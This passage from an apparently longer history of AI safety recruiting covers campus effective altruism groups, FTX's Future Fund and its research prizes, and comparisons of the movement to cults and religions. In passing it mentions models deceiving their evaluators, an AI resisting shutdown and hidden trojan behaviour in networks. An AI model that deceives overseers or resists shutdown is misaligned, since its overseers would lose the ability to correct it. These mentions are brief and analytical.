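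He thought that when someone with no background in AI leaves an introductory course convinced that AI safety matters most, something has probably gone wrong. Commenters rebutted this fairly easily, pointing out that people decide climate change or poverty is the most urgent problem without studying climate science or development economics. He had already said that widely accepted causes need less evidence, but one commenter replied that this means deferring to society, whose priorities aren't especially well reasoned either. Another said that two out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and that it would be better to ask whether students can explain their reasons in their own words.

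The commenters were right about the test, but which students the organizer follows up with matters more than how many chose AI. If an organizer pursues only the two students who chose AI, everyone in the resulting club will have chosen AI, even though most of the cohort chose something else and nobody changed their mind. The president suspected something similar. He wrote that he had probably overestimated how much facilitators influence anyone, and that people who become heavily involved tend to have already held compatible views.

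Other students recognized the pattern. One had helped restart a club at another university but left because the others wouldn't discuss criticisms of AI safety. Another commenter recalled a new member who said they "should" think AI safety was the top cause but, when asked what they really thought, said mental health. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied that he had also felt pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups drifted this way partly because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

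### Retreats

According to the former president, retreats weaken people's usual defenses against persuasion. Students in an unfamiliar place don't want to stand out by disagreeing with their hosts. They spend days hearing confident claims about subjects they know little about, with no time to read opposing views, so they end up trusting the speakers. He had spent much of his own retreat nodding. Afterwards, he found that people approved without question when he called himself a longtermist who cared about AI safety, but expected him to justify his doubts when he began to have them. After several months and some critical essays, he decided that he "got duped".

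But when he hosted a retreat for new members from four universities, he convinced none of them to take effective altruism seriously. He felt like a failure, although he knew that convincing people wasn't supposed to be the goal. Retreats evidently don't reliably persuade students. Still, he had felt pressure to convert people though nobody had told him to, much as Marius Hobbhahn had when he counted conversions among academics.

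The head of CEA's university groups team apologized in the comments, because the president had attended one of CEA's own events. The official accepted that retreats carry risks but rejected the idea that they work mainly by disabling people's judgment. Students seldom get several free days to think about how they want to live, the official argued, and at a retreat they can meet people who have changed their lives in response to these ideas. The official had also felt out of place at early retreats but didn't regret going, and advised students to keep friends outside the movement who would argue with them.

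A more damaging comment came from someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The workshops used an intense atmosphere to make people receptive to new ways of thinking. The commenter considered this inherently risky, but was impressed that the workshops taught only how to think. Many of the staff feared extinction, yet the commenter never heard them apply the lessons to AI. This person strongly supported effective altruism, but became much less keen on recruiting at universities after learning that campus groups were using such settings to promote a particular cause. The testimony is useful because the commenter had used the method and thought it worked.

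One commenter defended the pressure itself, though with some discomfort. This person argued that most people do normal things, and that some need a push before they act on important ideas but are often grateful afterward and wish they had started sooner. Others, the commenter said, act on ideas they haven't thought through because their friends do, and may still do good work. Gratitude is weak support for this argument, because converts tend to feel it whether or not their new beliefs are true.

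### Paying the organizers

The former president called his pay "outrageous" and said it hadn't made him take the work more seriously. Students run most other college clubs without pay, and he thought most organizers came from wealthy families and would have done the work anyway. He proposed paying only those who needed the money.

An organizer elsewhere had the opposite experience. This student had felt guilty about spending time on the group before being funded, and at least doubled that time afterwards. The CEA official had worked part-time jobs in college and was glad to swap them for running a group. Both kinds of experience are plausible, since payment can give one student more time for a group without increasing another's effort.

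Pay may also influence what organizers believe. A commenter reasoned that students who expect more money for promoting AI safety than for promoting effective altruism in general will tend to promote AI safety, and may then come to believe in it sincerely because it is uncomfortable to push a view one doesn't hold. The student who had left the restarted club was "quite certain" they could get CEA money by lying about prioritizing AI safety. But CEA's official said it most often turned groups down because the organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them, and that interviewers tested applicants' understanding by raising counterarguments. The student never applied under false pretenses, so the thread doesn't show whether the interview would have caught the lie.

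An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada objected to the generalization and wrote that "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" would have been a better title, given the evidence presented. The Waterloo group ran no introductory fellowships, paid nobody and spent its grants on things like a hackathon.

### A question or an answer

One commenter replied that if AI really is where people can do the most good, it should dominate, and treating it like any other cause would be a mistake. Another answered that this missed the complaint, which was that groups invited students to work out for themselves how to do good and then steered them toward an approved conclusion. A group could avoid that by saying openly that it was about AI safety. MacAskill also wanted AI safety to have its own movement, partly because he worried that it would otherwise take over effective altruism.

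Stanford's AI safety club, which Gabriel Mukobi started in 2022, was an early example of such a separate group. Its invitations named AI safety as the subject, though the email to mailing lists that September didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. Nitasha Tiku focused on the club in a July 2023 Washington Post story. She counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many with leaders paid by Open Philanthropy, and reported that the clubs taught machine learning and helped students get jobs.

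In his announcement, Mukobi had drawn his plan as a tree. The soil was a broad group of students, and the club would "funnel" the most promising of them up through the roots and trunk. In spring 2023, after Yoshua Bengio and others publicly called for a pause in AI development, he emailed the lists again, linking each word of a sentence to a different recent warning. By July, 100 students had completed the club's discussion courses. Tiku found Mukobi patient in person and more measured than in his emails. Mukobi said he understood why some people thought the movement was cultish.

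Stanford's faculty disagreed among themselves. Paul Edwards and the epidemiologist Steve Luby taught the class on human extinction together, and both helped launch a Stanford research initiative with Open Philanthropy's money. Luby had rearranged his lessons to emphasize the dangers of AI, and said that nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Edwards was struck that safety writers revised their forum posts in response to comments, a process he saw as similar to peer review but without the experts. He called it "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's work on ethical AI, said that talk of extinction had "hijacked" the conversation and drew attention away from harms already happening, such as racist mortgage algorithms.

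Edwards's recollections suggest that the clubs didn't create the interest. He began helping to design the class in 2018 and soon found that some students cared more about AI destroying humanity than about surveillance or autonomous weapons, several years before Open Philanthropy began paying student leaders. However, Mukobi is the only student the story quotes, and nobody in it describes leaving a club or feeling pushed. The story is better evidence of how much organization was behind the recruiting than of what being recruited was like.

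On the Effective Altruism Forum, organizers responded calmly to Tiku's article. An Open Philanthropy employee thanked her for letting the foundation respond before publication and confirmed her total for its spending. The employee added that under 5% of it had gone to student groups and courses, and that most organizers received far less than the maximum she reported. One reader found the article "within tolerance" and fairly supportive. Another pointed to phrases such as "dorm-room musings" and suspected that it was mainly meant to promote controversy.

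### Unable to decide

Social expectation can distort someone's thinking even when nobody is recruiting very hard. A data scientist who helped run Finland's effective altruism group had a master's degree in computer science and about five years' experience. For years she couldn't say what she thought about AI risk, and in 2022 she wrote a long account of trying to work out her view.

At first she avoided the question. She decided that misuse of AI was the real worry, then that she wasn't talented enough for safety work, then that "AI" at her job and "AI" among effective altruists were different things. But friends were basing their views on hers, and one had become less worried because she wasn't worried. So she read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made her take the risk less seriously, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which she found much more credible. She also joined an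 online course on AI safety.

In the course discussions she began to speak as a persona she called "me but AI safety compatible". This persona used the right slang, said "we" about the field and didn't mind people talking about programs as though they were human. After each meeting she felt relieved that the others "didn't notice anything". She then realized that what she learned this way changed only the persona's opinions. She never raised her own doubts, so nobody could answer them and she couldn't revise them.

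She had reasons to fear either conclusion. If the risk was serious, her teachers and nearly all her colleagues were wrong. If it wasn't, a movement that claimed to follow the evidence had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it and lose friends. She eventually asked those friends, who said they would still want her in the group, at least as long as she didn't actively work against AI safety. She concluded that she had mostly placed the expectation on herself. She was still undecided about the risk when she finished writing.

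Her account suggests that a welcoming group can keep someone from agreeing as well as from disagreeing. Apart from social expectation, she had trouble getting her questions answered. People often sent links that didn't address them. When she asked friends what had convinced them, they usually said they had always thought AI risk important, which fits the Columbia president's guess about who stays. The course's designer replied that she was probably unconvinced largely because her standards were unusually high. The designer also rewrote a passage she had criticized for describing a program as learning to deceive its human evaluators. She thought the evaluators had simply labeled images badly.

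### Beyond a few campuses

The Columbia essay draws on one group and on conversations with organizers at other selective American universities, and its writer said he didn't have a complete picture. The Waterloo group worked quite differently. A facilitator on CEA's online version of the fellowship, where participants had no local community to impress, said that participants defended their own views easily and ended up working on a variety of causes. CEA said that the universities it chose to focus on took up around half of its groups team's attention, so the selective campuses are a reasonable guide to what the recruiters most wanted to build, though a poor guide to the average club.

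The accounts are also a skewed sample of the people at those campuses. Former members with a grievance have a reason to write, and readers who share it have a reason to comment. Students who were happy mostly carried on, and those who disliked the first session mostly never came back. *Bad omens* points out that organizers seldom learn why someone left, and may get only a polite excuse even if they ask. To find out how common these experiences were, a group would have to follow up, a year or so later, with everyone who came to its first meeting, including those who never returned. The accounts from 2021 to 2023 include no such follow-up. They also contain little about machine learning researchers, because the Finnish data scientist was the only person already working in the field who described their own recruitment at length.

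## Prizes, stipends and the fall of FTX, 2021 to 2023

Student groups received only a small part of the money spent on AI safety recruiting. Effective altruism had so little money early on that William MacAskill lent the Centre for Effective Altruism £7,000, his entire savings, to pay its first staff. By 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed large sums to effective altruist causes.

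FTX's foundation opened a grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, in February 2022, and MacAskill was one of five people who ran it. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year, and possibly $1 billion. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which about $20 million went to AI and $34 million to effective altruism itself. It also gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to spend on projects they thought promising, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The fund didn't publish a list of these people.

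### What the prizes paid for

Machine learning researchers were most likely to notice the prizes. In autumn 2022 the ML Safety Newsletter devoted an issue to them. They totaled $1,125,000, excluding the Future Fund's own contest.

| Prize | Total | What entrants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS safety workshop, best papers | $50,000 | Submit a strong paper on safety |
| NeurIPS safety workshop, risk analyses | $50,000 | Explain how their paper bears on catastrophic or existential risk |
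| Trojan detection | $50,000 | Tell whether a network hides behavior that certain conditions would set off |
| Uncertainty estimation | $100,000 | Get models to recognize morally ambiguous situations |
| Inverse scaling | $250,000 | Find tasks that language models do worse as they grow |
| Forecasting | $625,000 | Build models that predict world events |
| Future Fund contest | $15,000 to $1.5 million each | Change or inform the fund's views on the future of AI |

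Most of this was ordinary for computing, where sponsors have long paid people to solve stated problems. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 such prizes, including the US military's 2004 race for self-driving cars and Netflix's $1 million contest, which ran from 2006 to 2009, to predict how users would rate films. It also counts more than 300 current competitions on the website Kaggle. By that standard, offering $250,000 for finding weaknesses in language models was generous but not unusual.

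The workshop awards were more unusual. Workshops are small meetings that researchers organize alongside a large conference. One at NeurIPS 2022, *Machine Learning for Autonomous Driving*, offered financial help with attending, which is common. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022) named the main conference's outstanding papers and one older paper that had stood the test of time. Researchers value those awards mainly for prestige. The $50,000 that one workshop offered for its best papers was out of proportion to these awards, and the other $50,000, for relating a paper to human extinction, had no obvious counterpart.

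In July 2022 the Future Fund put $490,000 into a summer program called ML Safety Scholars, while Open Philanthropy paid student organizers. These sums looked lavish on campus but less so to anyone comparing them with industry pay. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

### Gebru's objection

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models. According to Time, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute. In November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt, Wired published Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. She objected to the $100,000 in awards at the NeurIPS safety workshop, which the FTX Future Fund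 sponsored. She argued that research priorities follow money and that effective altruism's influence on AI research had helped create a race to build harmful systems.

FTX's funding of Anthropic supports Gebru's claim about a race much better than the workshop's paper awards do. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 newsletter item, cites the New York Times as finding that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. Of this, $500 million went to Anthropic, which builds large language models, while the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. The prizes Gebru singled out came to one five-thousandth of Anthropic's share. If FTX's money influenced the direction of AI research, it did so mostly by helping one company train more capable models. Anthropic's defenders would reply that its presence makes the race safer.

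The workshop's organizers thought it was the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risk. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety lists the workshop among its projects, had earlier left most of that discussion out of a paper for academics because he expected them to balk at it. The workshop was more candid, since anyone who entered for the second $50,000 could see what the organizers cared about. But the organizers were now paying people to discuss the subject, which was open to objection even when done candidly.

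### Warnings before the collapse

Some effective altruists had been uneasy about the money for months. In March 2022 Nathan Young wrote *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*. He had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and found it "surreal" that he could now consider applying for a salary five times as large.

The next month, George Rosenfeld (2022) gave a longer warning in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*. He thought the spending was probably very good overall and wasn't sure that much needed to change. But students were getting free flights, retreats and dinners, and outsiders often saw the movement's spending as wasteful and self-serving. He also worried that financial incentives would affect what people in the movement believed. He compared the risk to the movement's reputation to the "unilateralist's curse",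 in which many people can each take a harmful step alone, so one person's bad judgment is enough for it to happen. Even if most funders were careful about appearances, one mistake could make headlines and stay in people's minds.

Others worried more about whom the money would attract. The Atlas Fellowship offered a $50,000 scholarship with no strings attached. One post from the period, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, predicted an influx of "resume padders" and mentioned online chat groups devoted to gaming grant applications. The claim about the chat groups is hearsay, but the incentive to game applications was clear.

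MacAskill responded in May, in 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022). He wrote that the movement could fail by damaging its culture and wasting money, or by being too timid to use it. He thought the second failure was less noticeable and might be more likely. He asked for "judicious ambition", which included avoiding unnecessary extravagance. His and Rosenfeld's warnings about spending were sensible, but the damage in November came from how the donor had got the money.

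### November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw deposits that the company had largely spent, invested, given away or promised to others. The Future Fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, who had run the fund, added a note to its contest announcement saying the fund was now very unlikely to pay the prizes. He said he was very sad about the disruption to contestants, who had been working on their entries since September. Oliver Z of the Center for AI Safety confirmed on the Effective Altruism Forum that a competition had also lost its funding.

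Some work continued after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,433,000 for the Center for AI Safety, partly for competition prizes at NeurIPS, and the safety workshop went ahead on 9 December.

Open Philanthropy, by then the only very large donor left, temporarily paused most of its longtermist grantmaking, though it kept its existing commitments and still considered urgent requests. It also invited applications from people who had never received their Future Fund money or who wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It later spent $753,162 helping individual grantees change careers. Some of the affected projects were conventional machine learning research. Tom Goldstein, a professor at the University of Maryland, received $350,000 over three years through the same scheme to study how neural networks generalize from their training data.

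After FTX collapsed, grant recipients had to consider whether the money was rightfully theirs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had received $1.25 million. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC concluded that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and promised to return it. ARC said the decision was easy because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters, but would be harder for organizations that had already spent theirs. It returned the grant in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. Effective Ventures, the umbrella body for several of the movement's organizations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced a settlement in *EV updates*. It paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

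Fortune (2025) reported that FTX's estate sold its stake in Anthropic for more than $880 million, which made it easier to repay customers, although their holdings were valued at prices from the day of the bankruptcy.

Critics have three suspicions about the money, and each needs different evidence. One is that people who took Bankman-Fried's money share his disgrace. The others are that donors bought agreement and that they distorted the research agenda, and these would matter even if he had been honest.

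### The donor's disgrace

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. A researcher who took a grant from him a year earlier isn't complicit unless they had reason to know of the fraud. The same is true of universities. Stanford received about $5.5 million from FTX-related entities, largely for pandemic research, and Fortune (2023) reported that the university would return the money. Few people would conclude that the source of the funding made that research unsound.

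There are small signs that machine learning researchers could make this distinction. The December newsletter item came from DeepLearning.AI, the education company founded by Andrew Ng, who had dismissed worries about superintelligence. It called FTX's deceit appalling, but expressed sympathy for the safety groups, gratitude to donors who support AI research of all kinds, and concern that recipients might lose money they needed. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* publicized a prize that four of the university's computer scientists had won at the safety workshop a few weeks after the collapse, though the department could have kept quiet if the connection embarrassed it.

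Effective altruism couldn't separate itself from FTX so easily, because Bankman-Fried had given in its name and one of its founders had helped him give. The economist Tyler Cowen's criticism was about competence rather than guilt. He argued that people at the Future Fund had failed to see the threat to their own fund, so he doubted their ability to predict threats to humanity. This is a fair reason for humility but a weak argument about AI. FTX's customers and professional investors missed the fraud as well, and whether a capable AI system would resist shutdown doesn't depend on who noticed it. His criticism applies more to people who ask others to trust their judgment than to people who offer an argument others can check.

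### Paying for agreement

The Future Fund's contest is the best test of whether donors were buying agreement, because it paid people to change the donor's mind. The fund thought there was a 15% chance that, if someone developed AGI by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It made similar offers for changing its estimate of a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by 2043.

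These terms slightly favored skeptics when changes of mind are measured in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Moving from 15% to 7% cuts the odds by a factor of about 2.3, while moving from 15% to 35% roughly triples them. For the largest prize, a skeptic had to cut the odds nearly sixfold and a pessimist to raise them 17-fold. The fund also offered $200,000 for the best critique of its position, and wrote that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow".

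A skeptical professor could still have doubted the judging. The fund chose the winners, relied partly on people it trusted to say which entries deserved attention, and wouldn't explain its decisions. To address this objection, it promised at least $200,000 to any entry that a panel of independent forecasters thought had been wrongly denied one of the largest prizes. FTX collapsed before anyone could see whether the fund would pay an opponent. The next year, Open Philanthropy took up the question of AGI by 2043 in the contest that Geoffrey Miller entered.

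The workshop's second $50,000 is harder to defend. According to the organizers' forum announcement, it would go to researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with existing arguments about it. According to the newsletter, papers should discuss how they related to the *reduction* of such risks. An author could meet the first condition by arguing that the risk is negligible, but the second takes the risk for granted. The organizers may not have intended any difference. Writing a paragraph about a risk doesn't oblige anyone to believe in it, but a researcher who added one to win a share of the $50,000 had still been paid to write within the organizers' assumptions.

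Vael Gates's interviews suggest that money gets researchers' attention more easily than it changes their beliefs. Gates paid researchers for an hour of their time, and most of those who answered a question about working on alignment still said no. The greater danger was probably that people would feign agreement to get money. When the fund described its network of private grantmakers, one forum user objected to publishing their names, because the grantmakers might then suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money. The same person had heard from a former grantmaker who left partly because of the flattery. Such flattery can make a movement seem more persuasive than it is, especially to its own members, who hear agreement from people with a reason to offer it.

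### Choosing the problems

Researchers need salaries and tend to study what someone will pay for, so money can alter a field without changing anyone's opinion. This is the strongest part of Gebru's argument, and it doesn't depend on FTX. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe close early ties between donors and ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. They also link rationalist culture's influence to the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

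Recipients reply that somebody had to fund the work. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, which leaves alignment researchers dependent on donors who fear advanced AI. This argument is stronger for research on losing control of future systems than for safety research in general. Doctoral students in London held the *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* nine days before FTX's bankruptcy. A doctoral training center in safe and trusted AI, backed by the British state research funder, supported the workshop, and the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, supplied the poster prize. Governments have since spent much more.

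Another reply is that industry money is everywhere in machine learning, so philanthropy is hardly a special source of bias. That works against a critic who takes a technology company's salary without complaint, but it does little against Gebru, who lost her job at such a company over a paper criticizing the kind of product it makes and then founded an institute outside the industry. Industry money also doesn't cancel the bias from philanthropy, and both push toward large models when a donor to AI safety invests in the company building them.

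The projects look more like existing research with a new source of money than research distorted by that money. Goldstein's question about how networks generalize would interest any machine learning department. The Oxford team's winning paper was about penalizing a system for side effects, a topic that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already listed in 2016.

The influence of funding is hardest to judge in mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. He is an unusual person to make this complaint, since his own center has relied on donations and prizes. But by one count, grants specifically for interpretability total about $1 million, far too little to explain the attention it gets. That count excludes what companies spend on their own research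 teams, so Hendrycks could be right about Anthropic but wrong about the grants. Students may also find it fascinating to look inside a model.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown since the Future Fund closed. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers working on "navigating transformative AI", nearly seven times what the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. Some of this money reaches ordinary computer science departments. In September 2025, according to a university notice that Granted AI reproduces, associate professor Huan Sun won two competitive safety grants from Coefficient Giving. But a few like-minded donors also pay for much of the training of new safety researchers, so people pursuing ideas those donors dislike may find it hard to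 attract students as well as grants.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules to guard against a monoculture, such as requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and document their methods so that outsiders can challenge their claims. Those rules would help a skeptic check results that a donor had funded, but wouldn't reveal which proposals the donor had turned down.

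## Comparisons with cults and religions, 2007 to 2026

Critics who think that a few donors have made AI safety a near-monoculture sometimes also call it a religion or a cult. The comparison is older than the organized recruiting of machine learning researchers. It combines the claims that the beliefs resemble those of religions that expect the world to end soon, that the recruiting resembles religious conversion, and that some groups control their members' lives. Scholars can check the claim about beliefs by reading what advocates wrote, but the claim about recruiting requires evidence of what recruiters did, and the claim about control requires evidence of what happened to members who disagreed or tried to leave.

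### A warning from Yudkowsky

In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (December 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed allegations in The Register, a technology news site, that leading Wikipedia administrators kept a secret mailing list and had become obsessed with banning critics. One had supposedly decided that a user was a spy because the user was so productive. Yudkowsky argued that if the allegations were true, ordinary loyalty to one's own side explained the behavior. He thought any group with an unusual goal drifts toward cultishness unless its members keep resisting, just as a house warms up when the air conditioning stops. He included good causes and groups whose slogan is rationality.

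He also thought it was a mistake to ask whether a group is a cult, because loyal members feel obliged to say no. He preferred to ask how cultish it is and in which respects. For example, one can ask whether scientific journals favor well-known authors and whether hiding authors' names from reviewers helps.

A reader pointed out that the comparison with heat is strictly true only if there are more possible cultish groups than sane ones, which Yudkowsky hadn't shown. Another hoped that groups devoted to rationality would at least find criticism harder to dismiss, but someone replied that they could redefine rationality to exclude the critic's methods. The essay rests on one set of allegations and an analogy, so it is better as a warning than as evidence that groups drift this way.

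By about 2012, some LessWrong users feared that search engines would link the site with cults, so they began writing "phyg", a simple letter-substitution code for "cult". Ten years later, in a discussion of the post *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a commenter regretted this, arguing that a secret word for "cult" is more cultish than a few search results. Another thought it was sensible to discuss a group's faults without giving material to people looking for scandal. The code may well have made discussion calmer among regulars, but it would do little to reassure a newcomer who asked what it meant.

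### Orthodox and Reform

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote *Reform AI Alignment* in November 2022, halfway through a year at OpenAI. He granted "some truth" to the charge that alignment is a religion with prophets, scriptures and a god that doesn't exist yet, but replied that technology advances whether or not anyone believes in it. He joked that the religion was big enough to have a Reform branch, as Judaism does, alongside an Orthodox one led by Yudkowsky and MIRI.

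He described the two branches as having different attitudes to persuasion. The Orthodox saw limited value in public outreach and felt they had to reject the norms of mainstream science because it moved too slowly. Reform members wanted the support of both the public and mainstream scientists. They also wanted to study existing AI systems, since this was one of the few ways to learn whether a safety idea worked.

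In the comments, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended the Orthodox. He accepted four of Aaronson's eight contrasts as roughly right and called the other four unfair. He said the Orthodox would love mainstream science to join them, but he doubted it would change fast enough. He agreed that it is hard to get feedback from reality about controlling an AI that might deceive people. He said this was a main reason for Orthodox pessimism, since people are terrible at solving problems without feedback. The comparison with religion seems most apt here, because believers can't test a prophecy about the end of the world in advance either. But the same lack of evidence should also trouble anyone who is confident that such a system would be safe.

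Few readers fitted either the Reform or the Orthodox label. One agreed with Reform on five points, the Orthodox on two, and neither on the last. Another reader, Hyman Rosen, liked the analogy because he thought both kinds of AI worrier were wrong, just as both kinds of Judaism were. He wrote that gods don't exist and neither does the risk these people make careers of worrying about. Aaronson replied that GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had already needed a safety team to stop them producing racist abuse and deepfakes. These examples showed that AI could be harmful but didn't answer Rosen's doubts about extinction.

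On LessWrong, a critic in *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* objected that Aaronson had reinforced the idea that AI safety is a religion and had created new tribes. The opening post of the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Benefits/Risks of Scott Aaronson's Orthodox/Reform Framing* suggested that the Reform label could let newcomers take the arguments seriously without joining anything radical, though it might also be a "gateway drug" to Orthodox views. Another participant thought outsiders would at least learn that there was more than one camp. Aaronson kept the label, and it was the first topic of his podcast interview with Filan (2023) the following April.

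### Less friendly versions

By 2023 outsiders were making the comparison more harshly. In March, Ellen Huet wrote in Bloomberg Businessweek about the Bay Area social scene around AI risk, where people often shared houses, employers and partners. Women from the scene alleged sexual harassment and abuse, and said that others had played it down. The allegations are serious whatever one believes about AI, but they concern a particular social scene and are poor evidence about a doctoral student who stopped at Marius Hobbhahn's poster or a student who joined a reading group in Toronto.

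In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm funds AI companies, published an essay saying that AI risk had become a cult. He also argued that AI is not dangerous because it is mathematics and code, and so has no wish to kill anyone. An advocate could answer with instrumental convergence, which doesn't require the machine to have feelings. Calling AI risk a cult doesn't help settle that dispute, though it offers a reason people might believe in the danger if the argument for it were bad.

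In late 2025, Transformer published a more careful comparison by Naomi Saphra, who mentioned people who try to recruit you to their religion. She was explaining why most academics had until recently dismissed alignment, which David Krueger said they considered "very fringe". She didn't claim that safety advocates' beliefs were religious or that the advocates controlled anyone. People who realize that a caller is a missionary often stop listening before they hear the argument, and some researchers may have treated safety advocates the same way.

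She also said that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with alignment mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Students can be eager to enter a field their professors distrust, especially when it offers training and jobs.

Krueger has suggested that another reason for the distrust was that LessWrong had given credence to unsupported claims, such as the idea that AIs might base decisions on what other imaginary AIs would do. He wrote that some established researchers therefore placed its members at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know a little and are extremely confident. Advocates could help answer this complaint about competence by submitting their work to expert reviewers, but researchers who feel preached at mainly want recruiters to stop pushing.

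### The end of the world

Scholars first made the comparison about people who looked forward to advanced AI. In 2008 Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, analyzed popular books in which the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil imagined a paradise created by robots and AI. An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws on his work and describes a period of upheaval before the new Eden in such stories, as in many Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. Apocalyptic thinking is now an established topic in the study of AI and religion. Singler and Eiviler, in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, list it among their themes, along with the language of gods and less explicit forms of religiosity.

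Safety advocates fit Geraci's pattern less well than Moravec and Kurzweil do. In the Book of Revelation, God's victory is certain and nobody can call off the end. Advocates believe that people can prevent the catastrophe and that nothing guarantees a good outcome if they fail. However, they share with many religious movements the belief that they live at the decisive moment in history. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, writes in the 2025 Asterisk article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that Yudkowsky's early essays implicitly promised readers something close to salvation. Those who learned to think better would become successful and happy, and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan says this promise is false.

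The closest parallel is a thought experiment that a LessWrong member called Roko proposed in 2010, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it was possible but didn't help create it. Yudkowsky said the post had caused some readers psychological harm and banned discussion of it, which helped make "Roko's basilisk" famous. It resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because hell would be so bad. Isbrücker (2024), in *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, warns that concentrating on the most extreme visions of AI may obscure larger facts. The warning applies here, since neither Vael Gates nor Hobbhahn used the basilisk to persuade researchers.

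Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview with the anthropologist Beth Singler, describes people using familiar symbols to understand AI. This could explain why both enthusiasts and worriers sound religious without either group having founded a religion. The resemblance doesn't show who is right, because a true warning that something terrible will happen soon unless people act would also sound like a prophecy. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay made the same distinction about climate change. The reader agreed with an economist who had described the campaign against global warming as a religion, but thought the skeptics were probably wrong about the science.

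### Recruiting as conversion

In October 2022 the forum post *EA may look like a cult and it's not just optics* said that a suspicious outsider might see effective altruism as a group that spends heavily on converting people and calls this "community building". The writer didn't think the movement was a cult in the extreme sense, but found the impression understandable.

One commenter replied that if something the movement does is bad, it is bad for a specific reason, "not because it is also a thing cults do". Resemblance to a cult would matter in itself only if organizations with a few cultish traits came under pressure to acquire more. Yudkowsky had claimed in 2007 that they do, but the commenter doubted it. If the commenter is right, a student group with mildly cultish habits can correct the bad ones and ignore the resemblance, whereas Yudkowsky's claim implies that it should also worry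 about acquiring more.

Brennan's article contains an example of each. Leverage Research, an independent research organization, started with a theory of psychology, and some of its research groups later fought each other with occult rituals. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, recruited talented young people and encouraged them to think that the future depended on them. Mike Blume, a former resident, remembers getting out of bed because "the lightcone", slang for the future of the observable universe, depended on it. But he also came out of a depression there, learned to program, and now has an ordinary job and gives money to AI safety and global health. So drift is possible but not inevitable, though two cases are too few to show how common it is.

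The evidence about recruiters is mixed. Hobbhahn and the former president of Columbia's effective altruism group felt pressure to convert people, but the president's retreat, Hobbhahn's conversations and Gates's interviews led few people to change what they did. University departments also recruit students with talks and free food, but they seldom suggest that choosing another subject could contribute to the end of the world. That suggestion probably explains much of why AI safety recruiting feels religious.

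### Criteria for control

Many scholars prefer "high-control group" to "cult" for a group that governs its members' information, relationships and exit, though the two terms are about equally hard to define. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult* found no established academic definition or checklist for cults. It was published anonymously because the writer did not want to become the first name people associated with "EA as a cult".

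Former members and psychologists have nevertheless published lists of warning signs. *Common Properties of Potentially Destructive and Dangerous Cults* (Brailey, 2007) reproduces one by the psychologist Margaret Singer. The first sign on her list is a supreme leader whose rulings members can't appeal to anyone outside the group. Steven Hassan, who left the Unification Church and became a counselor, looks for control of behavior, information, thought and emotion, including financial dependence and fear of leaving. The table compares three settings on four points that such lists commonly cover.

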